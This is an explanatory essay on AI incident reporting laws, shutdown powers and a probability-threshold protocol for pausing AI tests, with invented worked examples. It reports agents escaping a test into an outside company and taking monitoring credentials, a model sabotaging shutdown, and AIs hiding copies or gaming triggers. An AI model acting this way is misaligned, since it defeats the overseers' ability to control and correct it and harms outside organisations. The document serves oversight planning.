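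Every deadline in the table starts when the developer learns of the incident, so a company with poor monitoring has more time to report. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false police tip. If the tip had qualified, a 72-hour rule would still have let Anthropic report it on the 75th day.

The differences between the deadlines matter most if the danger is still present. If an unfixed weakness has a 2 per cent chance each day of causing another incident, the chance of at least one more is about 6 per cent over three days and 26 per cent over fifteen. Reporting late does little harm if the developer has already fixed the weakness, but it could do a great deal if the developer wrongly believes it has, because an outside expert who saw an early report might notice the mistake.

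The reports could also improve later probability estimates. Under California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the state's first annual report on critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027. A count over several years would show how often such incidents happen, but because California's definition is narrow, it will exclude most near-misses and many of the break-ins that preceded the law's first report.

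### Powers to order a shutdown

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. It would require large AI companies to be able to cut off users, stop a model from running and shut it down. They would also have to report any of four kinds of incident to the secretary of homeland security within 15 days:

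- a model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- its unintended conduct causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage;
- it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The secretary could order a shutdown after determining that one of these incidents "has occurred". Only the second kind requires deaths or damage. The secretary could act if a model hid a single action from its monitor, although the order would have to be proportionate to the incident. As at Pinatubo, the rule uses an observed event in place of a probability.

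The bill also provides for action before an incident, when there is evidence of a "credible risk" of one. A company could slow the model down, disable one of its capabilities, suspend it, or move services that depend on it to a backup. Slowing a model down is much less disruptive than switching it off, so it makes sense at a lower probability of an incident. But the secretary would only have to consider requiring companies to be able to take these steps, and the emergency power does not cover a credible risk.

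A bigger weakness is that the four definitions exclude events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", in which testers look for a model's flaws. OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test when they entered Hugging Face. A lawyer could argue that the test ended once they reached a real company, but the bill does not settle the point. The exclusion is useful because testers often deliberately provoke deception, and having to report every success would discourage them and overwhelm the government with reports. Limiting the exclusion to events that stayed inside the test environment would keep this benefit without exempting break-ins.

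An order under the bill could take effect quickly. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but would have to comply in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. These rules make a mistaken shutdown hard to reverse for the first few days, which is acceptable if the secretary uses the power rarely. Reporting is slower, and the secretary might not hear of an incident for more than two weeks.

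California is considering a broader power to order an immediate shutdown "in an emergency", as recommended in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The recommendations would also widen incident reporting and require companies to have verified protocols for shutting down their own models. The legislature would have to define an emergency and decide who declares one. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

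Under a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, and that Politico published in October, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Unlike the emergency power in the Kill Switch Act, the draft does not require an earlier incident. But a judge would decide, after hearing from a government agency and a company that knows far more about the model. Courts can issue temporary orders within a day or so, which is fast enough for some dangers but much too slow for an agent already moving through a network.

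The European Commission already has a related power under the AI Act. It can ask a developer to reduce a risk after an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern", and it can have a model restricted or withdrawn. Because an evaluation takes time, this power is better suited to a dangerous product than to an incident that has just begun.

### What "imminent" would mean as a probability

A court would need both a probability and a period to define "imminent" numerically. Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within a year, and the risk is the same every day. The chance is then about 1.4 per cent over the next two weeks and 0.1 per cent over the next day. A judge might let the model run if the court considered only the next day, but would probably block it if the court considered the whole year.

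It also matters whether the catastrophe itself must be close or only the threat of it. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), a case about contaminated land, the US Supreme Court held that an imminent danger requires a threat that is present now, even if its effects come later. On that reading, a model that had shown it could escape and was likely to try might pose an imminent risk even if any disaster was months away. A court that required the disaster itself to be close would probably wait for much stronger evidence.

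The probability at which a government should act depends on how much harm it is trying to prevent. Suppose that blocking a model for a month costs $500 million and would certainly prevent a catastrophe. If the catastrophe would cost $1 billion, blocking is worthwhile when the chance of it happening that month is above 50 per cent. If it would cost $100 billion, the threshold is 0.5 per cent. Any single threshold written into law would therefore be too high for the worst dangers or too low for lesser ones, which is probably the best argument for not including one.

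That argument does not rule out a short table of figures. The space agencies' thresholds for asteroids fit in three rows, even though they depend on size and time to impact as well as probability. But astronomers can reliably calculate the odds, and no one has a comparable method for AI. The government and the company would each bring experts with different estimates, and their dispute could outlast the danger. Legislators may also avoid a number for political reasons, since a vote for a 5 per cent threshold would be a vote to let companies run a 4 per cent risk of killing many people.

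If the law doesn't specify how likely a harm must be, judges may use a threshold they already know. In most American civil cases, the side bringing the claim must show that it is more likely than not to be true. That standard sets how sure the court must be of a fact, but it is easily confused with how likely the harm must be. If a judge required a catastrophe to be more likely than not, the government would lose even when a model had a 20 per cent chance of killing thousands.

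A judge who keeps the two apart can still reach odd results. Suppose the government argues that a model has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, or only 1 per cent if the government's analysis is wrong. A judge who is 60 per cent sure that the analysis is right should put the overall chance at 12.4 per cent (0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 1). A judge who is 40 per cent sure should put it at 8.6 per cent. The government would win before the first judge and lose before the second, although their estimates are close and both are far above the thresholds for a very large catastrophe.

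According to Biometric Update, a 2025 Senate bill would have had the Department of Energy test advanced models to assess the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", including loss of control. An estimate made before an incident would give a court a starting point, though it would need revising once it was known how the model behaved during the incident.

### China's emergency framework

China is adding AI to its general system for national emergencies. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes the system's four phases as prevention, warning, response and recovery. The response phase has clear precedents from other emergencies, but at the time the authorities were still developing concrete mechanisms for preventing and warning of AI disasters.

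China's emergency law sets four colour-coded warning levels for natural disasters, industrial accidents and disease outbreaks. Officials choose a level based on how urgent the danger is, how it is developing and how much harm it could do. These criteria include the future course of an event, which the American definitions mostly leave out, but they don't include probability. A scale made for floods and epidemics would also need different signs for AI. Officials can measure a river's height, but a model's good behaviour in a test may mean only that it detected that it was being tested.

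Some AI incidents would also fall under China's cybersecurity rules, which took effect in November 2025. These require most network operators to report serious incidents within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure to do so within one hour. These deadlines give officials a chance to intervene while an intrusion is still going on. They also leave little time to find out what happened, so many first reports will be wrong or incomplete.

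### The companies' own thresholds

*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* suggests that China could borrow from the safety frameworks of the leading AI companies, which tie planned safeguards to a model's dangerous capabilities. These frameworks are the closest AI equivalent to the asteroid thresholds, but they apply mainly to decisions about developing and releasing a model.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set thresholds by capability in the 2025 versions of their safety frameworks. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. OpenAI calls a capability "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels" and runs tests meant to give early warning that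 a model is approaching them.

The companies require stronger safeguards when test results indicate that a model has crossed a capability threshold. None of the three companies sets a threshold for the probability of harm. A capability threshold covers only part of the risk, which also depends on whether someone misuses the model or the model misbehaves, and on whether the safeguards then fail. Capabilities are a good place to start because companies can test them more easily than they can estimate those later steps.

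In February 2026, Anthropic moved closer to a threshold based on likelihood. It dropped an earlier promise to stop training whenever its safeguards fell behind, and said it would delay development if it was leading the AI race and judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant. Anthropic's leaders decide whether both conditions are met, and "significant" is as open to disagreement as "imminent".

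The frameworks contain much less about an incident already under way. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised procedures and exercises for three situations: a model reaching a capability threshold in training, a security incident involving its weights, and a severe weakness in a released model. None of these quite fits an unreleased agent that breaks out of a test. Under its framework, Google DeepMind aims to share information with governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. OpenAI's framework mostly covers the safeguards a model needs before release or, at the Critical level, during development.

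California has tried to fill this gap by requiring large developers to describe in their frameworks how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. Developers can meet this requirement without saying what evidence would make them stop a test. Because the state defines these incidents so narrowly, a company could also comply without a written plan for an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

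An incident can also be evidence that a model has crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI's agents found and used a previously unknown flaw in early July, which showed more about their hacking ability than many planned tests would have. If a company's framework requires a new capability assessment after an incident like this, the existing thresholds can trigger action during the incident. The assessment would have to be quick, because OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face within about a week of finding that flaw.

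## A protocol for acting on risk estimates in an AI incident

An engineer who sees an AI agent behaving oddly has to decide whether to stop it, and existing laws and company frameworks give little help with that decision. Researchers have proposed four other approaches: acting on agreed warning signs, following a staged plan, telling the government within a day, and setting a numerical limit on risk. None is enough alone, but a protocol based on probability estimates can borrow from all of them.

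### Warning signs instead of probabilities

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes watching AI systems the way intelligence agencies watch for signs of an attack. The paper, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, lists seven warning signs. These include deceiving people, resisting shutdown, acquiring resources without permission, and "scheming", which means secretly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend.

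Their scale runs from Level 0 to Level 5 and does not use probabilities. At Level 1, the signs appear only in research or controlled tests. At Level 3, they recur in ordinary use. At Level 4, there is measurable harm, or three or more signs appear together. At Level 5, the means of control have failed. The scale also marks a point after which only destructive measures can make a system safe again.

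The best argument for this approach is that people can check an observation. In one experiment that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. That result is much harder to dispute than a colleague's estimate that the risk is 3 per cent. At Pinatubo, alert levels based on observations did more to get people to evacuate than the scientists' percentages did.

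But a scale like this can lag behind the danger. The message board that OpenAI's agents were using on 27 June appeared in a controlled test, so it was a Level 1 sign, labelled "low". The same agents' tests led to the break-in at Hugging Face two weeks later. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that a dangerous system may already be in wide use by Level 4.

### Staged plans

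*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that developers write and rehearse escalation plans. *AI Emergency Preparedness*, by Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), had already asked the US government to prepare its own triggers, an emergency unit and regular drills.

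*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes possible stages. Class 0 measures affect at most a single data centre. Class 1 measures restrict wider infrastructure, for example by shutting down computing clusters or parts of a network. Class 2 measures shut down critical infrastructure such as electricity, which would itself be a catastrophe.

Gruetzemacher also distinguishes accidents from deliberate resistance by an AI. An accident, such as a group of agents interacting too fast for anyone to follow, tends to end once somebody disconnects them, so an automatic circuit-breaker that people can easily reset is suitable. An AI that works against its operators will adapt to each measure, so officials should authorise increasingly severe steps and keep each one in place until they verify that the threat is gone.

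A staged plan saves people from inventing a response under pressure and keeps the response in proportion to the danger, but it doesn't specify how sure they must be before moving up a stage. For Class 2, Gruetzemacher wants "extremely high-confidence verification", which the threshold rule does not obviously support. If a shutdown would kill 10 million people but certainly prevent an extinction that would kill 8 billion, it is worthwhile when the chance of extinction is above 0.125 per cent. If it would kill a billion, the threshold is 12.5 per cent, which is still far from certainty. The better argument for his caution is that nobody could reliably tell a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction from a 1 per cent chance, and the shutdown's victims could not be brought back.

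### Notice within 24 hours

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that a developer should write a "national security case" before releasing an advanced model. This is a structured argument, with evidence, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. Any event that weakens one of the case's claims would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours.

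Nobody would have to wait for harm, or judge how likely it was, before reporting. If OpenAI had claimed in such a document that agents in its tests could not reach the internet, it would have had to report more than six weeks before the break-in, when its staff saw agents doing so in late May. Ortega models the proposal on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, which also require reports of near-misses or early signs of harm. An agency that learns of an incident early can help contain it and make other developers fix the same weakness.

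The proposal covers only publicly released systems, which would exclude the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. Ortega notes that developers could write similar cases for internal use. A report also only transfers the decision to an official.

### Compton's three in a million

The idea of a numerical limit on catastrophic risk goes back to the atomic bomb. In 1942 American physicists considered whether a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere or the oceans. Arthur Compton, one of the bomb project's leaders, later discussed this with the novelist Pearl Buck. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her 1959 article, in which Compton says he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth was more than "approximately three in one million". Buck wrote that calculations put the chance slightly lower,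 so the work continued.

The calculation probably never produced such a figure. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) examined the scientists' report and found strong arguments that a runaway reaction would not happen, but no basis for deriving a probability. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, who had led the project's theoretical division, about the figure through an intermediary. Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head".

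Bethe had earlier written that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" because it was simply impossible. Just after the war he had been slightly more cautious. According to Time, he told a Senate committee that it seemed "extremely unlikely". Compton apparently never corrected Buck's article, so Adrian Kent infers that Compton did name the limit. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* and the 2025 news report *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* both give the limit as one in three million, nine times smaller than the figure in Buck's article.

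Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and three of his students have proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. Tegmark told reporters that it was not enough for companies to say "we feel good about it". According to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations*, he thinks a method shared by several companies would create political pressure for safety, and he estimates the danger at 90 per cent.

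The case for a ceiling is that, without one, the people who want to go ahead decide how much risk everyone else must bear. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge to save five minutes, at a 1 per cent risk of killing the whole family in the car. The driver should ask first, and any sane passenger would refuse.

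Around 2000, scientists reviewed whether a new American particle collider could produce a form of matter that would consume the earth. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts how one team calculated, on one set of assumptions, that the chance was below 1 in 5,000, and called this "a comfortable margin of error". After Adrian Kent objected, the team lowered the figure tenfold and stopped judging what risk was acceptable. Another team's main upper limit on the chance was 1 in 50 million, which still allows for an expected death toll of up to 120 in a population of 6 billion. Kent concludes that, before an experiment, society should agree on how much risk is acceptable and consult experts who have no stake in the experiment.

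A ceiling works best when there are months to decide, such as before a company trains or releases a model, and is much less useful during an incident. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). That is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit. Anyone who accepted both figures would oppose building the technology, but a standing estimate like this cannot settle whether to stop a particular test. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) adds that there is no scientific method for determining such odds, and that people who give them mean different things by "doom".

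### Before an incident: agree on the actions

A workable protocol would use warning signs to start the process and probability estimates to choose among staged actions, so a company needs to list those actions before anything goes wrong. The list below is for one event, an AI agent breaking into another organisation's computers within a week. All the figures are invented, including the $500 million loss from the break-in.

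| Action | Total cost | Share of loss prevented | Threshold | Reversible? | Who can order it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause the test for 12 hours | $1 million | 40% | 0.5% | Yes | Engineer on call |
| Stop all the model's tests for 3 days | $11 million | 80% | 5% | Yes | Head of security |
| Suspend all related models for 2 weeks | $26 million | 90% | 30% | Mostly | Chief executive |
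| Shut the models down permanently | $1,026 million | 100% | None | No | Board |

A 12-hour pause can prevent 40 per cent of a week's expected loss because engineers may find and fix the fault in that time. The threshold for pausing is therefore 1/(0.4 × 500), or 0.5 per cent.

Each later threshold is the probability at which an action becomes better than the action above it. Stopping all tests costs $10 million more than the pause and prevents another 40 per cent of the loss, so its threshold is 10/(0.4 × 500), or 5 per cent. Comparing it only with doing nothing would give a threshold of about 2.8 per cent, and a manager who used that figure would stop all tests at probabilities between 2.8 and 5 per cent, where a pause is the better choice.

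A permanent shutdown is never worthwhile here, because it would cost another $1 billion and prevent at most another $50 million of loss. Against a catastrophe that would cost $100 billion, the same step would be worthwhile at any probability above 10 per cent. The company therefore needs a separate list for each kind of event it fears.

The first action should happen automatically when an agreed warning sign appears, unless the engineer records a reason to let the test continue. The asteroid and Cuban cases suggest that automatic triggers suit steps that cause little disruption better than those that cause a lot. Rehearsals would show whether staff are willing to take even the less disruptive steps.

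### During an incident: from alert to decision

Once the pause is in force, staff can work through eight steps.

1. Save the evidence. Xiyue (2026), in *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, a proposal published to invite criticism, recommends securing logs and recording model versions before anybody settles on an explanation.
2. Define the event, the period and the condition. "The chance of a break-in within seven days if the tests continue unchanged" is clear enough to compare with a threshold. Stating the condition would avoid the confusion over the 50 per cent estimate for Ukraine.
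3. Give everyone the same evidence before anyone gives a number. OpenAI's incident leaders lacked a key clue, the message board, when tests restarted on 7 July.
4. Ask about five people to write down their estimates separately, so that the first number does not influence the rest. They should first read a short warning about overconfidence, like the one in Friedman's surveys, and one of them should estimate the chance of no break-in instead.
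5. Average the estimates, and keep the range and the reasons. Someone who did not investigate the incident should do this, as Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend for intelligence. If the estimates fall on both sides of a threshold, the group should discuss what evidence would settle the difference.
6. State how far the estimate might move and when, as the warning about asteroid 2024 YR4 did, then decide whether to act or wait.
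7. Write down what evidence would change the decision, and to what. This is the question that Neustadt and Fineberg wanted health officials to answer in 1976.
8. Set a time at which the estimate expires. President Ford had none to revise in the summer of 1976. Expiry should force a new estimate but leave precautions in place until somebody makes one.

These steps could take about an hour if the company has already prepared the forms and chosen the people. No experiment has tested the whole procedure in an AI company, and the studies supporting individual steps mostly come from calmer settings than a crisis.

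### An invented incident with three revisions

Suppose that on a Tuesday morning a monitoring tool detects unexplained network traffic from a hacking test. Five people estimate the chance of a break-in within a week if testing continues unchanged, then revise the estimate three times.

| Time | New evidence | Estimates | Average | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tuesday, 9:00 | Unexplained traffic | 1, 1, 2, 2, 4% | 2% | Pause the test |
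| Tuesday, 21:00 | An agent contacted an outside address | 6, 8, 10, 13, 18% | 11% | Stop all the model's tests |
| Wednesday, 15:00 | Agents hold passwords for an outside company | 20, 50, 65, 75, 90% | 60% | Suspend all related models; warn the company |
| Friday, 12:00 | The passwords had expired; the company finds no intrusion; engineers have closed the route | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5% | 3% | Lift the suspension after a day; keep the test paused |

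At 2 per cent, doing nothing has an expected loss of $10 million (0.02 × 500). The pause costs $1 million and leaves 60 per cent of that expected loss, for a total of $7 million. Stopping all the tests has an expected total of $13 million. The pause is therefore the best choice, even though there is a 98 per cent chance that nothing would have happened without it. The five people's estimates differ by a factor of four, but they all support the pause, so the group doesn't need to agree on a number.

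They also state how much new evidence could change the estimate. They expect the full logs by evening, and give a one in ten chance that the logs will show contact with an outside address, which would raise the estimate to 11 per cent. Otherwise they expect it to fall to 1 per cent. Weighted by their probabilities, the two outcomes average to the current estimate of 2 per cent. The pause lets them check the logs while the agents are idle.

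The logs do show outside contact. At an estimated risk of 11 per cent, keeping only the one test paused would have an expected total cost of $34 million, compared with $22 million for stopping all the tests and $31.5 million for suspending all related models. The head of security therefore stops all the tests.

On Wednesday only the lowest estimate, 20 per cent, is below the 30 per cent threshold for suspension. The person who gave it thinks the passwords may be harmless decoys that the test's designers planted. A call to the outside company can settle this, and the company needs a warning anyway. The chief executive does not wait for the answer, because the average is already twice the threshold.

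By Friday the estimate has dropped to 3 per cent. The chief executive still waits a day before lifting the suspension, in case new evidence raises the estimate again. The Pinatubo team's rules similarly delayed any lowering of the alert.

### After an incident: keep score

The company should keep every estimate, including those from false alarms, and record who made each decision and why. Estimates are hard to score once staff have acted on them. In the invented incident, the 60 per cent estimate was for a break-in "if the tests continue unchanged", but staff stopped the tests, so nobody knows whether one would have occurred otherwise. Marking the estimate as wrong because no break-in occurred would punish people for a successful intervention.

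They can instead score predictions about the evidence. The group gave a 10 per cent chance that the logs would show outside contact, and the logs did show it, so the prediction's Brier score was 0.81. One poor score means little, but about ten of every 100 predictions made at 10 per cent should come true. If thirty do, the company should treat its staff's next estimate of 10 per cent as closer to 30, and perhaps it should not lower anyone's alert until it has found out why.

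### Separating the estimate from the decision

Compton's approval of the world's first artificial nuclear reactor in 1942 is a warning about who should decide. He let it be built under the stands of the University of Chicago's football field, knowing that it might go out of control. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) reports that he chose not to tell the university's president, Robert Hutchins, a legal scholar. Compton reasoned that he should not ask a lawyer to judge nuclear physics, and later explained that "the only answer [Hutchins] could have given would have been—No".

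Compton was right that Hutchins could not estimate the chance of an accident. But whether to expose a city to that chance was not a question of physics, and expecting Hutchins to refuse was a reason to ask him. Xiyue describes this division of roles as "Experts diagnose, officials decide". In a company, the people who estimate a test's risk should not be responsible for its schedule, and the person who decides whether to run it should not be able to edit their estimates.

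At least one estimate should come from outside the company, which has commercial reasons to find a reassuring explanation. Outside evaluators would need access to the evidence within hours, so the company would have to arrange contracts and security checks beforehand. Evaluators who can't respond in time for the initial pause could join at the first revision.

The company should notify the government at three points. If an outsider may be in danger, it should call the relevant cyber-security agency immediately, at the same time as it warns the outsider. Whenever it goes beyond the first pause, it should report within 24 hours, which is Ortega's deadline. It should then send each revision until the incident closes. In the example, the first report would be due by Wednesday evening. Short pauses could go into a monthly summary, so that officials have a record of near-misses without getting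 a call about every unusual log entry.

Each report should include the event being estimated and the period covered, the average and range of the estimates, the actions taken, and the evidence that would change them. An official who knows that the estimate is 11 per cent and may change by morning can decide whether to warn other laboratories. The public mainly needs to know whether the company has stopped the model, who is investigating and when to expect the next update.

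Officials should make decisions that mainly burden people outside the company, such as restricting a network. Chatham House recommends emergency powers that take effect under predefined conditions, subject to limits set by the courts. It also suggests drafting international agreements before a crisis. The United States had an amendment on refrigerant gases ready years before countries adopted it at Kigali in 2016.

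### Will written odds distort the decision?

Thresholds give people a reason to adjust their estimates to get the decision they want. A manager who wants to keep testing may write 4 per cent instead of 6 because the limit is 5, and a nervous colleague may do the opposite. Averaging independent estimates reduces the effect. If the person who said 4 per cent on Tuesday morning had said 1, the average would have fallen only from 2 to 1.4 per cent, still well above the threshold for a pause. By that evening, the five estimates would have had to fall by a total of more than 30 percentage points for the tests to continue. The outside estimate and each person's record would make a distortion that large easier to notice, but neither would prevent a group with the same commercial incentive from being too optimistic.

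A victim's lawyer could also use written estimates against a company, by showing a jury that it put the risk at 6 per cent and carried on. The company's own lawyers may therefore prefer that nobody writes anything down. But the logs and messages about the warning signs would exist anyway, and a record showing that staff paused a test at 2 per cent would help the company's defence.

The problem remains for a company that continues because its estimate is below its threshold, if harm occurs anyway. Legislators could bar litigants from using the estimates in damages claims but still let them use the logs and decisions. That would make it somewhat harder for victims to prove their case, which may be acceptable if it gets companies to make estimates at all. Keeping the estimates secret would prevent corrections like the one in the collider dispute, where Adrian Kent could correct the first team's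 reasoning only because the team had published it.

### Can anyone estimate a very small probability?

Compton's figure suggests that people cannot estimate a probability as small as three in a million by judgment. There is some evidence from AI forecasters too. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that winning bots that capped extreme predictions tended to score better than those that didn't. One likely reason is that very high and very low forecasts are often overconfident.

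The protocol avoids most of this problem because its lowest threshold is 0.5 per cent, and forecasters estimate the chance of a break-in within a week rather than the end of the world. Past alerts provide some evidence about break-ins. Any cap on the estimates still has to be chosen carefully, because a forecaster who never goes below 1 per cent would call for a pause every time.

When estimating the risk of a catastrophe, the chance that the safety argument is wrong usually matters more than the estimate it produces. Suppose engineers calculate a risk of one in a million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their reasoning has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a flaw adds 1 in 100,000 to the risk, ten times what they calculated. An estimate of one in a million should therefore never be enough to cancel a precaution that takes little time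 or money.

### What if there are only minutes, or the AI has altered the evidence?

Some incidents will be over before five people can write down their estimates. For these, staff can estimate the risk for a class of alerts beforehand and let software act on that estimate. With the figures above, an automatic 12-hour pause is worthwhile if more than one alert in 200 would otherwise lead to a break-in. Gruetzemacher cites the existing rules that halt trading when share prices fall too quickly and the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor when it goes outside its safe limits. He also wants the AI to be left disconnected if its circuit-breaker fails.

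Automatically pausing OpenAI's agents after the alert of 19 July could have prevented much of what they did in the following hours. Automatically shutting off electricity or a national network would be reckless, because one false alarm could kill people. Advance planning can speed up the decision to shut those down, but a person with legal authority still has to make it. If an AI could do irreversible harm in minutes, a risk estimate is useful only if it is made before anyone switches the AI on.

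The AI may also have shaped the evidence. OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for its monitoring tool, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite research in which models behaved better when they seemed to detect that they were being tested. Clean logs are then weaker evidence that no agents are active. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that agents are still active, and that the logs would certainly be clean if they were not. If active agents had only a 5 per cent chance of leaving clean logs, finding clean logs would reduce the estimate to about 2 per cent. If they had a 60 per cent chance, the estimate would still be about 20 per cent. In the example, most testing could resume at 2 per cent but not at 20 per cent.

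Investigators should therefore prefer evidence the agents could not have reached, such as copies of logs on a separate system or records kept by the outside company. They should also keep the triggers secret from the models, since an agent that knew them could stay just below each one. Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile AI might leave dormant copies of itself to restart when people relax their restrictions, so a week without suspicious activity would not show that the AI was gone.

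### Should AI forecasters make the estimates?

AI forecasters are now good enough to be considered for estimating risk during an incident. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain. A year earlier they had led by 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result in July on a different test, although the institute last collected the human forecasts for that test in 2024.

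Estimating risk during an incident inside a laboratory differs from forecasting in a tournament. Metaculus gives the number of cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter as a typical question from its spring tournament, and public information helps a great deal with that. *The Copier Line*, a critique of ForecastBench, found that none of 527 forecasters demonstrably beat the market prices they had been shown. No such prices would exist for whether an agent had escaped from a secret test. Staff in the invented incident also had to update their answers three times in four days, whereas Metaculus's normal bot tournaments don't require forecasters to update theirs (Metaculus, 2026).

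An AI forecaster could still read thousands of log entries and give an estimate within minutes, even when the best human forecasters are asleep. But it might share the faults of the model under investigation, or follow instructions that the escaped agents had hidden in the logs. A company should therefore run another developer's model on an isolated computer and record its estimate separately from the human ones.

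For now, an AI forecaster should be able to trigger a short pause alone but be only one input to a decision on any stronger action. Adding more bots might not help, since Wilson found that a team of all 274 did much worse than the best ten. Four of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot. Before the next incident, a company could test whether its own staff are as good by giving them and an AI forecaster the same past alerts, with the outcomes removed, and comparing scores.
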